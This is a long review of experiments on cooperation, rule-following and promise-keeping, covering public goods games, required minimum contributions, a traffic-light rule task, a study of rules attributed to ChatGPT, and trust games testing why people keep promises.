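Cappelen, Gauri and Tungodden (2025), in *Cooperation creates moral obligations*, measured judgement instead, by asking spectators with no stake in the outcome to divide money between workers. They hired the workers online in sets of six, split each set into two groups of three, and offered each worker 6 dollars on top of a fixed fee for a short task. Some worked independently. Others worked cooperatively, earning the 6 dollars only if the two others in their group also finished. One worker in each set then lost the money by chance. A spectator, drawn from a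 representative sample of the US population, decided how much to transfer to that worker from one who had kept the money.

The researchers' earlier working paper, *Cooperation Creates Special Moral Obligations* (2018), reports choices by 1,015 spectators. When the two workers had been in the same group, spectators transferred an average of 1.75 dollars if the workers had cooperated and 1.37 if they had worked independently. With cooperation, the share of spectators who transferred nothing fell from 52 to 40 per cent. When the two workers had been in different groups, cooperation made almost no difference, with average transfers of 1.67 and 1.69 dollars. Spectators therefore treated people who had cooperated as having a stronger claim on those they had cooperated with, rather than as more deserving in general.

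The experimenters assigned the workers to these groups at random, and the workers could not talk to each other, so the claim did not come from choosing partners or promising them anything. This fits Hart's principle better than the consent view. But the principle concerns following the rules of a joint enterprise, whereas the spectators were deciding whether partners should share bad luck. They may also have thought the unlucky worker had helped earn the lucky one's 6 dollars and was entitled to part of it.

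Not everyone judged this way. For partners from the same group, Democrats transferred an average of $1.33 for independent workers and $2.16 for those who had cooperated. Republicans transferred $1.55 and $1.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment also doesn't show what the workers themselves would have done, because the spectators were giving away someone else's money. People may judge that a partner ought to share but be unwilling to share when they are the partner.

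### Unequal obligations

If sharing an obligation matters, people should respond to others' requirements as well as their own. Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch (2011), in *Asymmetric obligations*, tested this with 156 students in Bonn, who played a public goods game in fixed pairs for ten rounds. Each player had 100 units per round. The instructions obliged both players to contribute at least 80, both to contribute at least 20, or one to contribute at least 80 and the other at least 20. Players always knew both requirements but could contribute any amount from 0 to 100.

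Each unit contributed returned 0.6 units to each player. The computer checked a player with a probability of 1 in 12, then fined them 1.2 units for every unit below the requirement or rewarded them 1.2 for every unit above it. On average this added 0.1 to the return on each unit, so a player still lost 0.3 units for each one contributed. The incentive was the same at every level of obligation, and a purely selfish player who didn't mind the risk would have contributed nothing.

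| Player's own requirement | Partner's requirement | Average contribution in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 75 |
| 80 | 20 | 74.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 53 |
| 20 | 80 | 46 |

In the first round, players obliged to give 80 contributed much more than those obliged to give 20, but their partner's requirement made no significant difference. Players made these choices before they could react to each other. Over the ten rounds, contributions under the high requirement declined, while those under the low one stayed roughly stable. Pairs with two high requirements contributed a total of 150 units in the first round, compared with 106 for pairs with two low requirements. Averaged over all ten rounds, the totals were 117 and 103, and the difference was no longer significant.

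Riedel and Schildberg-Hörisch suggest that people feel bad about breaking their own obligation, whatever their partner is obliged to give. The last round offers some support for this. About half the players obliged to give 80 contributed less than 20, compared with about 30 per cent of those obliged to give 20. If breaking a rule feels equally bad however far someone falls short, a player who has already fallen short of 80 feels no worse for going below 20, whereas a player obliged to give 20 would be breaking their rule by doing so.

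This is good evidence that an obligation can work without being equal. It is weaker evidence that sharing doesn't matter, because every player had some obligation and knew the partner's. The experiment also cannot rule out modest effects of the partner's obligation. Players obliged to give 20 contributed 7 units less when their partner had to give 80. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it would also fit a small temptation to let the partner contribute instead.

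The researchers also did not ask players what they expected. Galbiati and Vertova found that a required minimum raised people's expectations of others, but in Bonn a partner who had to give only 20 typically gave around 50. If players foresaw this, they expected the two kinds of partner to give amounts much closer together than the required 80 and 20.

### Groups in which only some are bound

Cettolin and Riedl (2011), in *Partial Coercion, Conditional Cooperation, and Self-Commitment in Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, did ask about expectations, and had groups in which some members were under no obligation. They had 276 people play a public goods game once in groups of three. Each person had 50 tokens, and every token contributed paid half a token to each member of the group. In some groups, everyone was free to choose how much to contribute. In others, one randomly chosen member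 had to contribute at least 13 tokens, or at least 38, and all three members knew this. The chosen member could not enter a lower amount.

Before contributing, participants stated the lowest and highest amounts they expected from each of the others, and earned money for being right. Researchers can therefore see whether a change in expectations leads to a change in behaviour.

| Condition | Average contribution of members free to choose | Average contribution of the whole group |
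|---|---|---|
| Nobody forced | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| One member forced to give at least 13 | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| One member forced to give at least 38 | 17.5 | 25.5 |

Forcing one member to give at least 38 raised the group's average, but almost entirely because that member gave more. The free members knew she would give more, and their stated expectations of her rose, but they hardly gave more themselves. Pessimism about the other free member does not seem to explain why they gave so little more, since they did not expect that member to give significantly less.

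Yet within each condition, people who expected more from others did contribute more, as conditional cooperators would. One explanation is that generous people assume others are generous too, so the expectation doesn't cause the contribution. Another is that people want to match goodwill, and a forced contribution shows none. In the groups where one member had to give at least 38 tokens, free members contributed 12 on average if they expected her to give only the minimum, and 27 if they expected her to give more. Both explanations fit this difference, which is based on 13 groups in the first case and 7 in the second.

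The experiment was too small to show that expectations have no effect. If free members had fully matched the rise in the lowest average contribution they expected from the other two, they would have given about 9 tokens more than people in groups where nobody was forced. The observed difference was about 2 tokens, with a plausible range from about 6 fewer to about 9 more because contributions varied so much between groups. Free members might well match half of that rise, and this experiment would probably not have detected it.

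In another condition, members could commit in advance to give at least 13 tokens or at least 38, or make no commitment, and the computer enforced any commitment. Just over half committed to a minimum. Before contributing, everyone learned what the others had chosen. In groups where at least one member had committed, those who hadn't gave only 2 tokens on average. The average contribution across the whole condition was 16.6 tokens, not significantly more than the 15.6 in groups where commitments weren't available.

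Selection probably explains much of this. But the people who declined to bind themselves could see that others had chosen to do so, and they did not respond to this evidence of goodwill. Learning that others have accepted an obligation may encourage only people who are already inclined to cooperate.

### Common commitments compared with individual ones

In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared ways of agreeing on contributions to a public good. Participants in Munich played in groups of four whose members had different amounts of money and gained different amounts from the public good. Each person played five times, in a newly mixed group each time, and no one was told that the game was related to climate policy.

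Members first decided whether to join the negotiations, and those who joined had three minutes to make and revise proposals that the others could see. With individual commitments, each negotiator decided only her own investment. With complex common commitments, all the negotiators had to agree on a list of how much each would invest. With a uniform common commitment, each proposed a minimum investment for everyone, and the lowest proposal applied to all who had joined. In some sessions the computer enforced the commitments, and in others people could break them without penalty.

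The figures below are average investments for whole groups, including members who stayed out of the negotiations, given as percentages of the investment that would have earned the group the most.

| | Individual | Complex common | Uniform common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed, with enforcement | 40 | 33 | 73 |
| Invested, with enforcement | 45 | 48 | 83 |
| Committed, without enforcement | 65 | 25 | 78 |
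| Invested, without enforcement | 34 | 34 | 52 |

The enforced results, from 212 people, can be explained without anyone feeling obliged, because a uniform commitment makes it profitable to propose a high contribution. In the four-player game described earlier, a player who contributes one more token alone gets back only 0.4. If all four join and her proposal is the lowest, raising it by one token means that all four must contribute one more, and she gets back 1.6. She would get back 1.2 with three negotiators and only 0.8 with two, so raising the proposal is profitable only if at least three people join. In the experiment, over 80 per cent joined under every format.

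Complex agreements offered similar protection but were hard to reach. Only 43 per cent of those negotiations succeeded, though the successful ones secured 87 per cent of the ideal investment. When Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four members the same money and returns, again with enforcement, investment was 57 per cent with uniform commitments and 58 per cent with complex ones, compared with 41 per cent with individual ones. Being bound together seems to have helped in both cases. A uniform rule did better than a tailored one only when members differed and had no obvious way to divide the burden.

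Without enforcement, people no longer have an incentive to propose a high amount and then honour it. The 152 people in these sessions still invested 52 per cent of the ideal under uniform commitments and 34 per cent under each alternative. They invested more under an unenforced uniform commitment than people did under individual or complex commitments that the computer enforced.

This is the best evidence here that sharing an obligation can raise cooperation, although it covers only chosen obligations. Participants could stay out of the negotiations, and nobody who joined could be held to more than she had proposed. People saw each other's proposals in both formats, so the comparison is between two kinds of public obligation. The uniform format comes closer to Gilbert's joint commitment because each person accepts a plan for the whole group, while the individual format produces a set of separate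 commitments.

The 18-point gap could come from a sense of obligation to the group or from expectations about what others would invest. Without enforcement, people committed to 78 per cent of the ideal under the uniform format and 65 per cent under the individual one, and the higher commitments alone could have led conditional cooperators to invest more. But people also followed through more fully under the uniform format, where investment came to about two thirds of what groups had committed to, compared with about half under the individual format. This comparison is rough because the investment figures include people who had made no commitment. The better follow-through could reflect a stronger sense of obligation, but people may also have trusted a common minimum more than a set of individual pledges.

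An experimenter could separate the effect of sharing an obligation from the effect of expecting others to contribute by giving every member the same requirement, varying only whether they know that the others have it, and asking each what she expects the others to contribute. If knowing raises contributions only among people whose expectations rise, the effect probably comes from expectations. If it also raises them among people who expect no more than before, sharing has its own effect. To test for joint commitment, the experimenter could then let one member break the agreement. On Gilbert's account, the others are then no longer bound, whereas people who feel bad about breaking their own obligation should still feel bad about breaking it, whatever the other member does.

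## Obligations that people are given: rules and required contributions

Most obligations that people don't choose come with a penalty, which makes it hard to tell whether people respond to the obligation or to the penalty. If a city starts fining people for dropping litter and the streets get cleaner, people may be avoiding the fine, or they may just have noticed the rule. To separate the two effects, researchers either leave out the penalty or keep a small one constant while they change the obligation.

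### Changing the requirement but not the incentive

In their 2007 experiment, Galbiati and Vertova kept a small penalty. They put 108 students in Siena into groups of six, who played a public goods game once. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.3 tokens to each member of the group. The instructions required everyone to contribute at least 0, 4 or 16 tokens, depending on the session, but stressed that people could contribute any amount. As in the Bonn experiment on unequal obligations, each student had a 1 in 12 chance of being checked. Students who were checked lost 1.2 tokens for each token below the minimum or gained 1.2 for each token above it.

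If $c$ is a player's contribution, $T$ the group's total and $m$ the required minimum, the player earned on average

$$20 - c + 0.3\,T + 0.1\,(c - m),$$

where 0.1 is 1.2 divided by 12. One more token costs the player 1 and brings back 0.3 from the pot and 0.1 from the checks, a loss of 0.6 at every level of the minimum. Raising the minimum from 0 to 16 lowers average earnings by 1.6 tokens, but the reduction is the same for someone who contributes everything as for someone who contributes nothing. It therefore gives a selfish player no reason to contribute more.

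The design needs the reward as well as the fine because, with a fine alone, a higher minimum would also have changed the incentive to contribute. A player who had contributed 10 tokens would then gain 0.1 from the checks by adding another if the minimum were 16, but nothing if it were 4.

The one remaining difference is risk. Under a minimum of 16, a player who contributes nothing has a 1 in 12 chance of losing 19.2 tokens. Contributing 16 would remove that risk but cost her 11.2 tokens for certain, and few people are cautious enough to accept that.

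After deciding how much to contribute, the students filled in a schedule of conditional contributions and then guessed what the others had actually given.

| Required minimum | Average contribution | Average guess about others | Average across the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.30 | 9.44 | 7.81 |
| 4 | 9.36 | 8.69 | 10.31 |
| 16 | 15.05 | 14.67 | 12.62 |

Requiring 16 tokens raised contributions by 6.75 tokens, about a third of what each student had. Requiring 4 made no significant difference, probably because students gave about 8 without any requirement. Galbiati and Vertova ran only one session for each minimum, so differences in who turned up could explain some of the gap, though only a large difference could explain all of it.

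In one set of experiments, reported in *How laws affect behavior*, Galbiati and Vertova (2014) found that requested contributions had a sizeable effect on cooperation even without penalties or rewards. They had earlier regarded a requirement without consequences as only a suggestion. Adding incentives too weak to make contributing profitable strengthened cooperation further, although small incentives sometimes make people less cooperative.

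*Laws and Norms* also reports an experiment on obligations, but outside public goods games. Participants could choose actions that benefited themselves but might cause losses to strangers. Making them legally liable for the harm led them to behave more pro-socially. The penalties were too weak to deter a selfish person in some conditions, but enforcement was perfect in others, so the overall result is weaker evidence for the effect of obligation alone.

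### How long the effect lasts

A requirement that raises contributions once may not keep them high. In *Obligations and cooperative behaviour in public good games*, Galbiati and Vertova (2008) ran the game over repeated rounds and held the incentives constant. Different minimums again led to significantly different average contributions and changed how fast contributions declined, but did not prevent the decline. Contributions under the high requirement in Bonn also fell.

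Galbiati and Vertova also changed the minimum unexpectedly during the game. Contributions recovered for a while when they raised it, but kept falling as before when they lowered it. The higher requirement itself seems to have mattered. If any mid-game announcement were enough to make people start afresh, contributions should also have recovered when the minimum was lowered. Lowering it may have had little effect because many players were already ignoring the old minimum.

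These results are less encouraging than the 2014 finding that requests and weak incentives together strongly sustain cooperation. Contributions declined in two experiments that had weak incentives, so such incentives can't be relied on to stop the decline. The evidence that an assigned obligation raises cooperation at first is stronger than the evidence that the effect lasts.

### A rule that benefits nobody

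People who contribute what the rules require in a public goods game may do so because it helps the group. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) tested whether people follow rules for other reasons, using a rule that helped no one. Each participant, working alone, moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. Participants started with 20 units of money, worth 1 dollar in total, and lost one unit per second. The rule in the instructions was to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds, but participants could go through the red light at any time without penalty.

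The researchers ran four sets of experiments with 14,034 people, most of them American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the basic version, 70 per cent of 4,970 people waited for the green light. Another 2,762 people first answered questions about how much they would earn by waiting and by not waiting, and 58 per cent of them waited. Some people therefore seem to follow a rule by default until they think about what it costs them, though most people in the second group still followed it after working out the cost.

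The traffic light may have reminded people of real roads, where they are used to waiting, so Gächter and colleagues replaced it with a cross above a grey waiting area. Of 1,251 people, 60 per cent still waited for the cross to disappear. Waiting cost them only about 60 cents, however, so the experiment doesn't show what they would do if following the rule cost them a day's pay.

Some participants did the traffic light task three times without seeing what anyone else did. Among the 239 who had answered the questions about earnings, 50 per cent followed the rule the first time, 63 per cent the second and 59 per cent the third. Compliance did not decline the way contributions do in public goods games, where people usually see what others have given. This fits the view that contributions fall because people are disappointed in others. However, three attempts are few, and the task is so simple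 that people had little to learn.

Gächter and colleagues then added other reasons to follow the rule, one at a time. All participants in this experiment had answered the questions about earnings.

| Condition | People who followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Basic task | 55% |
| Breaking the rule cancels a 1-dollar donation to the Red Cross | 61% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of losing all earnings for breaking the rule | 62% |
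| The same, with a 90% chance of losing all earnings for breaking the rule | 78% |

The donation raised compliance by about 7 percentage points, and the 10 per cent chance of punishment added almost nothing. Weak penalties had much less effect here than in the 2014 public goods experiments. One possible reason is that a penalty in a group also reassures people that others will contribute, which a person alone at a traffic light doesn't need.

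### Expectations about others

Someone might follow an assigned rule only because she expects others to follow it. To test this, the Siena experiment had students fill in schedules stating what they would contribute at each fixed level of giving by others. Averaged over all these levels, students required to give 16 tokens were willing to contribute 4.8 tokens more than students with no requirement. That is about 70 per cent of the 6.75-token rise in actual contributions. The comparison is rough, since the schedule average includes levels of giving that few students expected, but it suggests that much of the effect did not depend on expectations.

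Expectations probably explain part of the rise too, since students required to give 16 expected about 5 tokens more from the others. Students required to give 4 contributed only 1 token more than students with no requirement, although they were willing to contribute 2.5 tokens more across the schedule and expected about the same from others. Each condition had only six groups, so chance may explain this mismatch.

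People have expectations about whether others will wait at a traffic light, even when each person faces it alone. Gächter and colleagues asked a separate group to guess what share of participants had waited, and the median guess was 60 per cent, close to the actual share. They also asked 159 people whether they would follow the rule depending on how many others did, and the answers affected what these people earned. When at most 20 per cent of others followed the rule, 28.5 per cent said they would too, and this rose to 56 per cent when more than 80 per cent of others did. A fifth said they would follow it in every case, and a third said they never would.

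Another 158 people answered similar questions about how many others disapproved of breaking the rule, and 19 per cent of them followed it whatever others thought. Combining these answers with those from a later experiment, Gächter and colleagues estimate that about 23 per cent of people follow the rule regardless of social expectations, and they take this as a measure of respect for rules. But each person answered questions about either what others did or what others thought, not both. Someone who would wait even if everyone else went through the red light might stop waiting if she learned that nobody minded. The share who would follow the rule whatever others did and thought could therefore be smaller than 23 per cent.

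In another experiment, participants saw the recorded movements of up to six earlier participants while doing the task themselves. With no one else on the screen, 77 per cent followed the rule. Seeing others follow it made no significant difference, but seeing six people break it reduced compliance to 55 per cent. In groups of two or more, a single rule-breaker reduced compliance by about 8 percentage points. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues also found that people break rules more often when they see others break them (*Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, 2025).

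If the same thing happens in public goods games, it would help explain why a requirement loses its effect. Seeing a few people ignore the requirement would lower others' contributions, and seeing people obey it wouldn't raise them again. Yet more than half of participants still waited after watching six others go through the red light, so expectations can't be the whole explanation.

### A number to aim at

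Students seem to have treated the required contribution as a minimum rather than a target. Many of those required to give 16 tokens gave between 16 and 18, which could be because the requirement gave them a number to aim at when they had no other idea of what to contribute. But the contributions of students required to give 4 did not cluster around 4 in the same way, and were spread much like those of students with no requirement.

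The schedules count against this explanation too. If people had been aiming at 16, the schedules of those required to give 16 would have been nearly flat, at about 16 whatever the others gave. Instead, conditional cooperators' schedules rose as steeply under a requirement of 16 as under none, but were higher at each level of others' contributions. This evidence is weakened by the fact that Galbiati and Vertova identified the conditional cooperators from schedules filled in after the students had read the requirement. They found 17 among the 36 students with no requirement, 29 under the requirement of 4 and 23 under the requirement of 16, so the three groups of conditional cooperators may contain different kinds of people.

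The amount a rule requires could also matter by showing what is fair when some people have more than others. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* reports that minimums act as a norm and may raise contributions in groups whose members have unequal amounts of money, especially when the minimum rises with what a person has.

### Following a rule without weighing the consequences

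The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authoritative rule is both a reason to act and an "exclusionary reason", meaning that someone who accepts the authority stops weighing certain other reasons for and against the act. A driver who thinks this way doesn't work out at each red light whether stopping is worthwhile. On the economic view, she does weigh the rule against everything else she cares about, even if she cares a good deal about following rules.

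Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill (2025), in *Norms as obligations*, tried to distinguish these views by observing whether people looked for information. They used a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money both players get. 784 Americans chose between option A, which paid them 6 tokens worth 10 cents each, and option B, which paid them 5. Half the time, the other player would get 1 token from A and 5 from B, and the other half it was the reverse. Deciders could find out which was the case before choosing, either free or for 1 cent.

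Some deciders saw a request to choose A, some saw a request to choose B, and others saw no request. The researchers set the request themselves to avoid the selection and signalling that can arise when participants choose their own rules. They gave no reason for the request, attached no penalty, and reminded people that they were free to ignore it.

Among those who chose without looking, about 14 per cent picked B when there was no request and about 65 per cent when there was a request for B. Without the information, the other player could expect 3 tokens from either choice. Those who picked B therefore gave up 10 cents for no expected benefit to anyone, which is hard to explain by generosity or by expectations of being repaid.

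The requests also reduced the share of people who looked at the other player's payoffs, from 32 to 25 per cent, whether the request was for A or B. Hoeft and colleagues think this supports Raz. They argue that if people were weighing the request against other concerns, those asked to make a sacrifice would have had more reason to look than those asked to do what paid them best.

The inference is shaky. Even on the economic view, someone who cares a lot about doing as she is asked has no use for the information once she has decided to comply, so she would stop looking under either request. The experiment also could not measure the difference between the two requests precisely. With about 260 people under each, the data are compatible with a real difference of 7 percentage points, which is as large as the whole reduction. That reduction, from 32 to 25 per cent, was only just significant, and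 the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance. The experiment is good evidence that people comply with a bare request, but much weaker evidence about how they think when they do.

### Pleasing the experimenter

Participants in experiments often try to do what they think the experimenter wants. A requirement makes that explicit, so this motive could explain much of the compliance in all these studies. Gächter and colleagues accept that people follow their rule partly in response to the experimenter's demand. They argue that this is not a flaw, because every rule is a demand and the experimenter is the authority who makes it. That is reasonable if the aim is to study how people respond to authority, but the results are then weaker evidence of how people behave when they have no wish to please whoever set the rule.

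Hoeft and colleagues point out that their requests did not mention the information, so a wish to please the experimenter doesn't directly explain why fewer people looked at it. It could explain this indirectly if people first decided to please the experimenter and then had no reason to look.

If people followed the rule mainly to please the experimenter, they should comply more when the experimenter knows who they are. Gächter and colleagues repeated the traffic light task with 103 students in a Nottingham laboratory, where the experimenter knew who they were, and 60 per cent followed the rule. Among the anonymous online workers who had answered the same kind of questions first, 58 per cent did. The laboratory sample is too small to rule out a difference of several points, but there is no sign of a large one.

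Another test is to tell participants that someone other than the experimenter set the rule. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, did this with 977 Americans recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Participants saw 20 coins, each worth 10 cents, which disappeared one per second until they pressed a button. The rule was to press it only after a minus sign on the screen had changed to a plus, and following it cost them 12 coins. The researchers told about half the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and told the rest that another American Prolific user had chosen it.

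About the same share of participants followed the rule when they believed ChatGPT had chosen it (64.3 per cent) as when they believed a person had (63.9 per cent). The study was large enough to conclude that any difference was probably smaller than 6.7 percentage points. Participants in both conditions also expected about the same share of others to follow the rule, and they judged breaking it about equally inappropriate.

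This is evidence about how people respond to a rule they attribute to an AI system, not about whether an AI system would follow a rule that people gave it.

ChatGPT did not invent the rule, either. The researchers described the task to it in 100 separate chats and asked whether it would implement the rule, and it said yes in 45. In an earlier survey, 28 per cent of 291 Prolific users had said yes. Participants in both conditions read the rule on a screen that the researchers had designed. If they saw the researchers as the real authority, they would comply equally whoever had supposedly chosen the rule. The experiment shows that people can follow a rule without believing that a human chose it, but they may have complied to please the experimenter.

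Suri and colleagues had expected people to comply more when they felt close to the rule setter. On a scale from 1 to 11, participants rated their closeness to ChatGPT at 3.9 on average and their closeness to other Prolific users at 5.7. Those who felt closer to the rule setter were more willing to follow the rule at any given level of compliance by others, but in the main task they complied only slightly more, and the difference could have been due to chance. If closeness itself made people comply, fewer people should have followed the rule when it came from ChatGPT. People who report feeling close to a stranger or a chatbot may also tend to follow rules.

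### Following a rule and cooperating

When a public goods game requires a minimum contribution, a person who obeys the rule also cooperates. But in the traffic light and coins tasks, waiting for a signal costs the participant money and helps nobody, so a compliance rate of 60 per cent doesn't mean that 60 per cent of people would cooperate.

A rule can make people less helpful. In the experiment by Hoeft and colleagues, some deciders learned that option A was better for both players. Almost all of them chose A when there was no request. When they were asked to choose B, about a fifth did, which cost them 1 token and the other player 4. The exact share is uncertain because only about 30 people faced that choice, and they had chosen to find out what the options would do. But the result shows that some people will follow a request even when they know it harms both players.

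People who follow rules also tend to cooperate. Suri and colleagues cite an earlier study by Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov, in which people who waited at red lights in a similar task later cooperated more in public goods games. Gächter and colleagues report that rule-followers are more likely to be conditional cooperators. One explanation is that both groups care about doing what is expected of them. If so, the people who most readily follow an assigned rule may already be among the more cooperative, and the rule has to influence the others to make much difference to the group. These correlations also don't show that giving someone a rule makes them more cooperative in matters the rule doesn't cover.

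## Obligations that people take on: promises and pledges

People often make promises that nobody can enforce. A friend who promises to help you move house on Saturday risks only your annoyance if he stays in bed. Participants in laboratory experiments risk even less, because they are anonymous and never deal with each other again. Yet those who promise to cooperate still tend to cooperate more than those who make no promise, and researchers have offered three explanations.

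### Three accounts of why people keep promises

One possibility is that people feel bound by the promise itself. Your friend turns up because he said he would, and he would feel bad about breaking his word even if you had forgotten the promise.

Another possible explanation is that he dislikes disappointing you. If so, the promise matters only because it led you to expect him. He would feel the same pressure if you expected him for some other reason, and none if you had never heard the promise.

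Alternatively, the promise may change nothing. Helpful people are more willing to promise, which is the same selection effect as before, and your friend may be a helpful person who would have come anyway.

The accounts predict different results when an experimenter interferes with the promise.

| What the experimenter does | If promises bind by themselves | If people dislike disappointing others | If promises only reveal who will cooperate |
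|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the promise from reaching the other person | Promisers still keep it | The promise has no effect | Promisers still cooperate more than others |
| Lets someone else's promise raise the other person's expectations | No effect | People cooperate more | No effect |
| Bans promises | Cooperation falls | Cooperation falls | Cooperation stays the same |

If people keep promises that were never delivered, the promises may have bound them, or they may have been inclined to cooperate anyway. It's also debatable whether an undelivered promise should bind anyone. On the standard conception of commitment, the other person has to acknowledge the assurance, so a promise she never received creates no obligation to her. But the person who wrote it may still want to do what he said he would.

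Guilt could play a part whether people care about keeping their word or about meeting others' expectations. In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) points out that the disagreement is about what triggers the guilt. People may feel guilty because they broke their word, or because someone ended up with less than she expected.

### The expectation a promise raises

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) develops a theory of guilt aversion, the dislike of disappointing others, and tests it with students in California. In the game, player A can stop at once, which gives each player 5 dollars, or let player B decide. B can take 14 dollars and leave A with nothing, or take 10 dollars and roll a die for A, who then gets 12 dollars unless it comes up 1. If A ends up with nothing, she can't tell whether B refused to roll or rolled a 1.

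A roll is worth 10 dollars to A on average. Let $\tau$ be the probability of a roll that B thinks A expects. B then believes that A expects $10\tau$ dollars, and by not rolling he leaves her short by that amount. If $\gamma$ measures how sensitive B is to guilt, he rolls when

$$14 - 10\gamma\tau < 10.$$

B earns an extra 4 dollars by refusing to roll, so he rolls if the guilt of refusing would feel worse than losing 4 dollars. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5. If B thinks A puts the probability of a roll at 60 per cent, the guilt would feel like losing 3 dollars, so he refuses. At 90 per cent, it would feel like losing 4.50 dollars, so he rolls. A promise can therefore make B cooperate by raising A's expectations, as long as B realises that it has raised them.

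When B could write A a message before A decided, the share of Bs who rolled rose from 44 to 67 per cent. In sessions where stopping gave each player 7 dollars instead of 5, it rose from 25 to 49 per cent. Messages from A to B made no significant difference. Across both versions of the game, 79 per cent of the 48 Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of the 43 who sent another kind of message or none.

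Charness and Dufwenberg also asked Bs to guess how likely A players thought a roll was, and paid them for accurate guesses. Bs who rolled made higher guesses than those who didn't, as guilt aversion predicts. But this doesn't show that these beliefs caused the rolling, because someone who has already decided to roll may assume that others expected it.

Bs who had promised guessed 63 per cent on average and the others 55 per cent, which seems a small gap to explain why 79 per cent of the first group rolled and only 33 per cent of the second. The measure was imprecise, however, because Bs guessed about A players in general rather than about the one who had read their message.

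### Vanberg's partner switch

To separate the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectation it creates, Vanberg had to compare people who faced the same expectation, only some of whom had made the promise behind it. He recruited 192 students in Jena for six sessions of 32. Each session had eight rounds, and no two students met more than once.

1. The computer paired the students, who took turns to send each other two short messages each. Neither knew which of them would later make the decision, so most promised to roll if it fell to them.
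2. The computer picked one student in each pair to decide. The decider could keep 14 euros and leave the recipient with nothing, or take 10 euros and roll a die that gave the recipient 12 euros with a probability of 5 in 6.
3. In half the pairs, the computer replaced the recipient with one from another pair. Deciders knew whether this had happened and could read the new recipient's earlier conversation, which they almost always did. Recipients didn't know, although everyone knew that the chance of a switch was one half.
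4. The decider chose. The recipient guessed what the decider would do, on a five-point scale from certainly rolling to certainly not rolling, and the decider guessed what the recipient had guessed. Both could earn money for accuracy.

A recipient who had received a promise could not tell whether the person who made it was still her partner, so her expectations were the same either way, and deciders knew this. If deciders only disliked disappointing people, they should have rolled as often for a stranger who had received someone else's promise as for a partner they had made a promise to themselves. They should have rolled more often for the partner they had promised if they cared about keeping their own word.

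| Decider's own message | Recipient | Deciders who rolled | Decider's guess about the recipient's expectation (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Same partner | 73% | 0.80 |
| Promise | New partner, promised a roll by someone else | 54% | 0.76 |
| Promise | New partner, not promised a roll | 52% | 0.62 |
| No promise | Same partner | 52% | 0.60 |
| No promise | New partner, promised a roll by someone else | 54% | 0.70 |
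| No promise | New partner, not promised a roll | 56% | 0.58 |

Promisers rolled 73 per cent of the time for the person they had promised and 54 per cent for a stranger who had received a promise from someone else, although they thought both recipients expected about the same. Selection can't explain the difference, because everyone in the comparison had promised and those who got a new partner were chosen at random. Deciders also realised that new partners who had received a promise expected more than those who had not, but were no more likely to roll for them.

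Students who had promised and were then given new partners chose to roll, the cooperative option, about as often as students who hadn't promised, so there is no sign that the promisers were more cooperative to begin with. That may be because 79 per cent of students promised, which made a promise a poor guide to character.

This is strong evidence against the view that people respond to any expectation a promise creates. It is consistent with a narrower view, that people feel guilty only about expectations they raised themselves. Switching partners would then relieve them of guilt, even though the new partner expects just as much. The experiment can't separate this explanation from a wish to keep one's word, since both predict that people will treat their original partner better than a new one.

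Deciders who kept their partner had usually also received a promise from that partner, so they may have been honouring an agreement or returning goodwill. Talking alone was not enough, because deciders who made no promise rolled for their own partner only 52 per cent of the time, though their conversations may also have been less friendly.

### Promises that never arrive

In the trust game described earlier, Ismayilov and Potters replaced half the receivers' messages with blank paper, and receivers knew whether their own message had been replaced before they decided whether to cooperate. *Self-Conscious or Fear of Hurting Another's Feeling?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the shares of receivers who cooperated.

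| | Message delivered | Message replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver had promised | 54% | 35% |
| Receiver had not promised | 42% | 14% |

Promisers cooperated more than non-promisers when the sender got a blank sheet instead of their message. This fits the view that promises bind, but Ismayilov and Potters attribute it to selection, meaning that people already inclined to cooperate were more likely to promise. They point out that average cooperation was slightly higher when they banned promises from the messages.

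Delivery made a difference of 19 percentage points among those who had promised and 28 among those who had not. If delivery mattered because the promise raised the sender's hopes, the difference should have been larger among those who had promised. People may find it easier to let down someone who has heard nothing from them.

This is hard to reconcile with Vanberg's result. His students exchanged promises before either knew who would decide, which resembles the agreements Gilbert describes. In the trust game, only the receiver promised, and she had an obvious motive, since a sender who believed her would pass her money. Promises may bind people more when both sides make them. Alternatively, receivers who couldn't promise may have written other things that had a similar effect, such as an appeal to fairness.

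Zhang and colleagues describe a later trust experiment with the opposite result. Receivers who had promised returned 7.38 on average if their message was delivered and 4.59 if it was not, while those who hadn't promised returned 5.11 and 5.67. The promise seems to have mattered only when the sender read it, which supports the explanation that people keep promises because they dislike disappointing others. But receivers had to state in advance what they would return in each case, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that seeing the two cases together led them to treat an undelivered promise as no promise.

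In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues had 60 students in Nanjing play a trust game under three conditions, with a new partner each time. The students first played without promises. Before the next game, they wrote down the share they promised to return for each amount the sender might pass, knowing the sender would never see these promises. Before the last game, they made the same kind of promise and the sender saw it.

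| Comparison | Average tokens returned | Average return minus the amount the sender passed |
|---|---|---|
| No promise and private promise | 57.6 and 63.8 | 3.7 and 10.9 |
| No promise and public promise | 59.1 and 69.5 | 4.3 and 5.7 |
| Private promise and public promise | 66.0 and 70.6 | 11.3 and 6.9 |

Each row includes only people whose partner passed them something in both games, so the figures for the same condition vary. Students returned more after making a private promise than after making no promise. They did not return significantly more when the sender could also see the promise, so Zhang and colleagues concluded that people keep promises because they have absorbed a norm of doing so.

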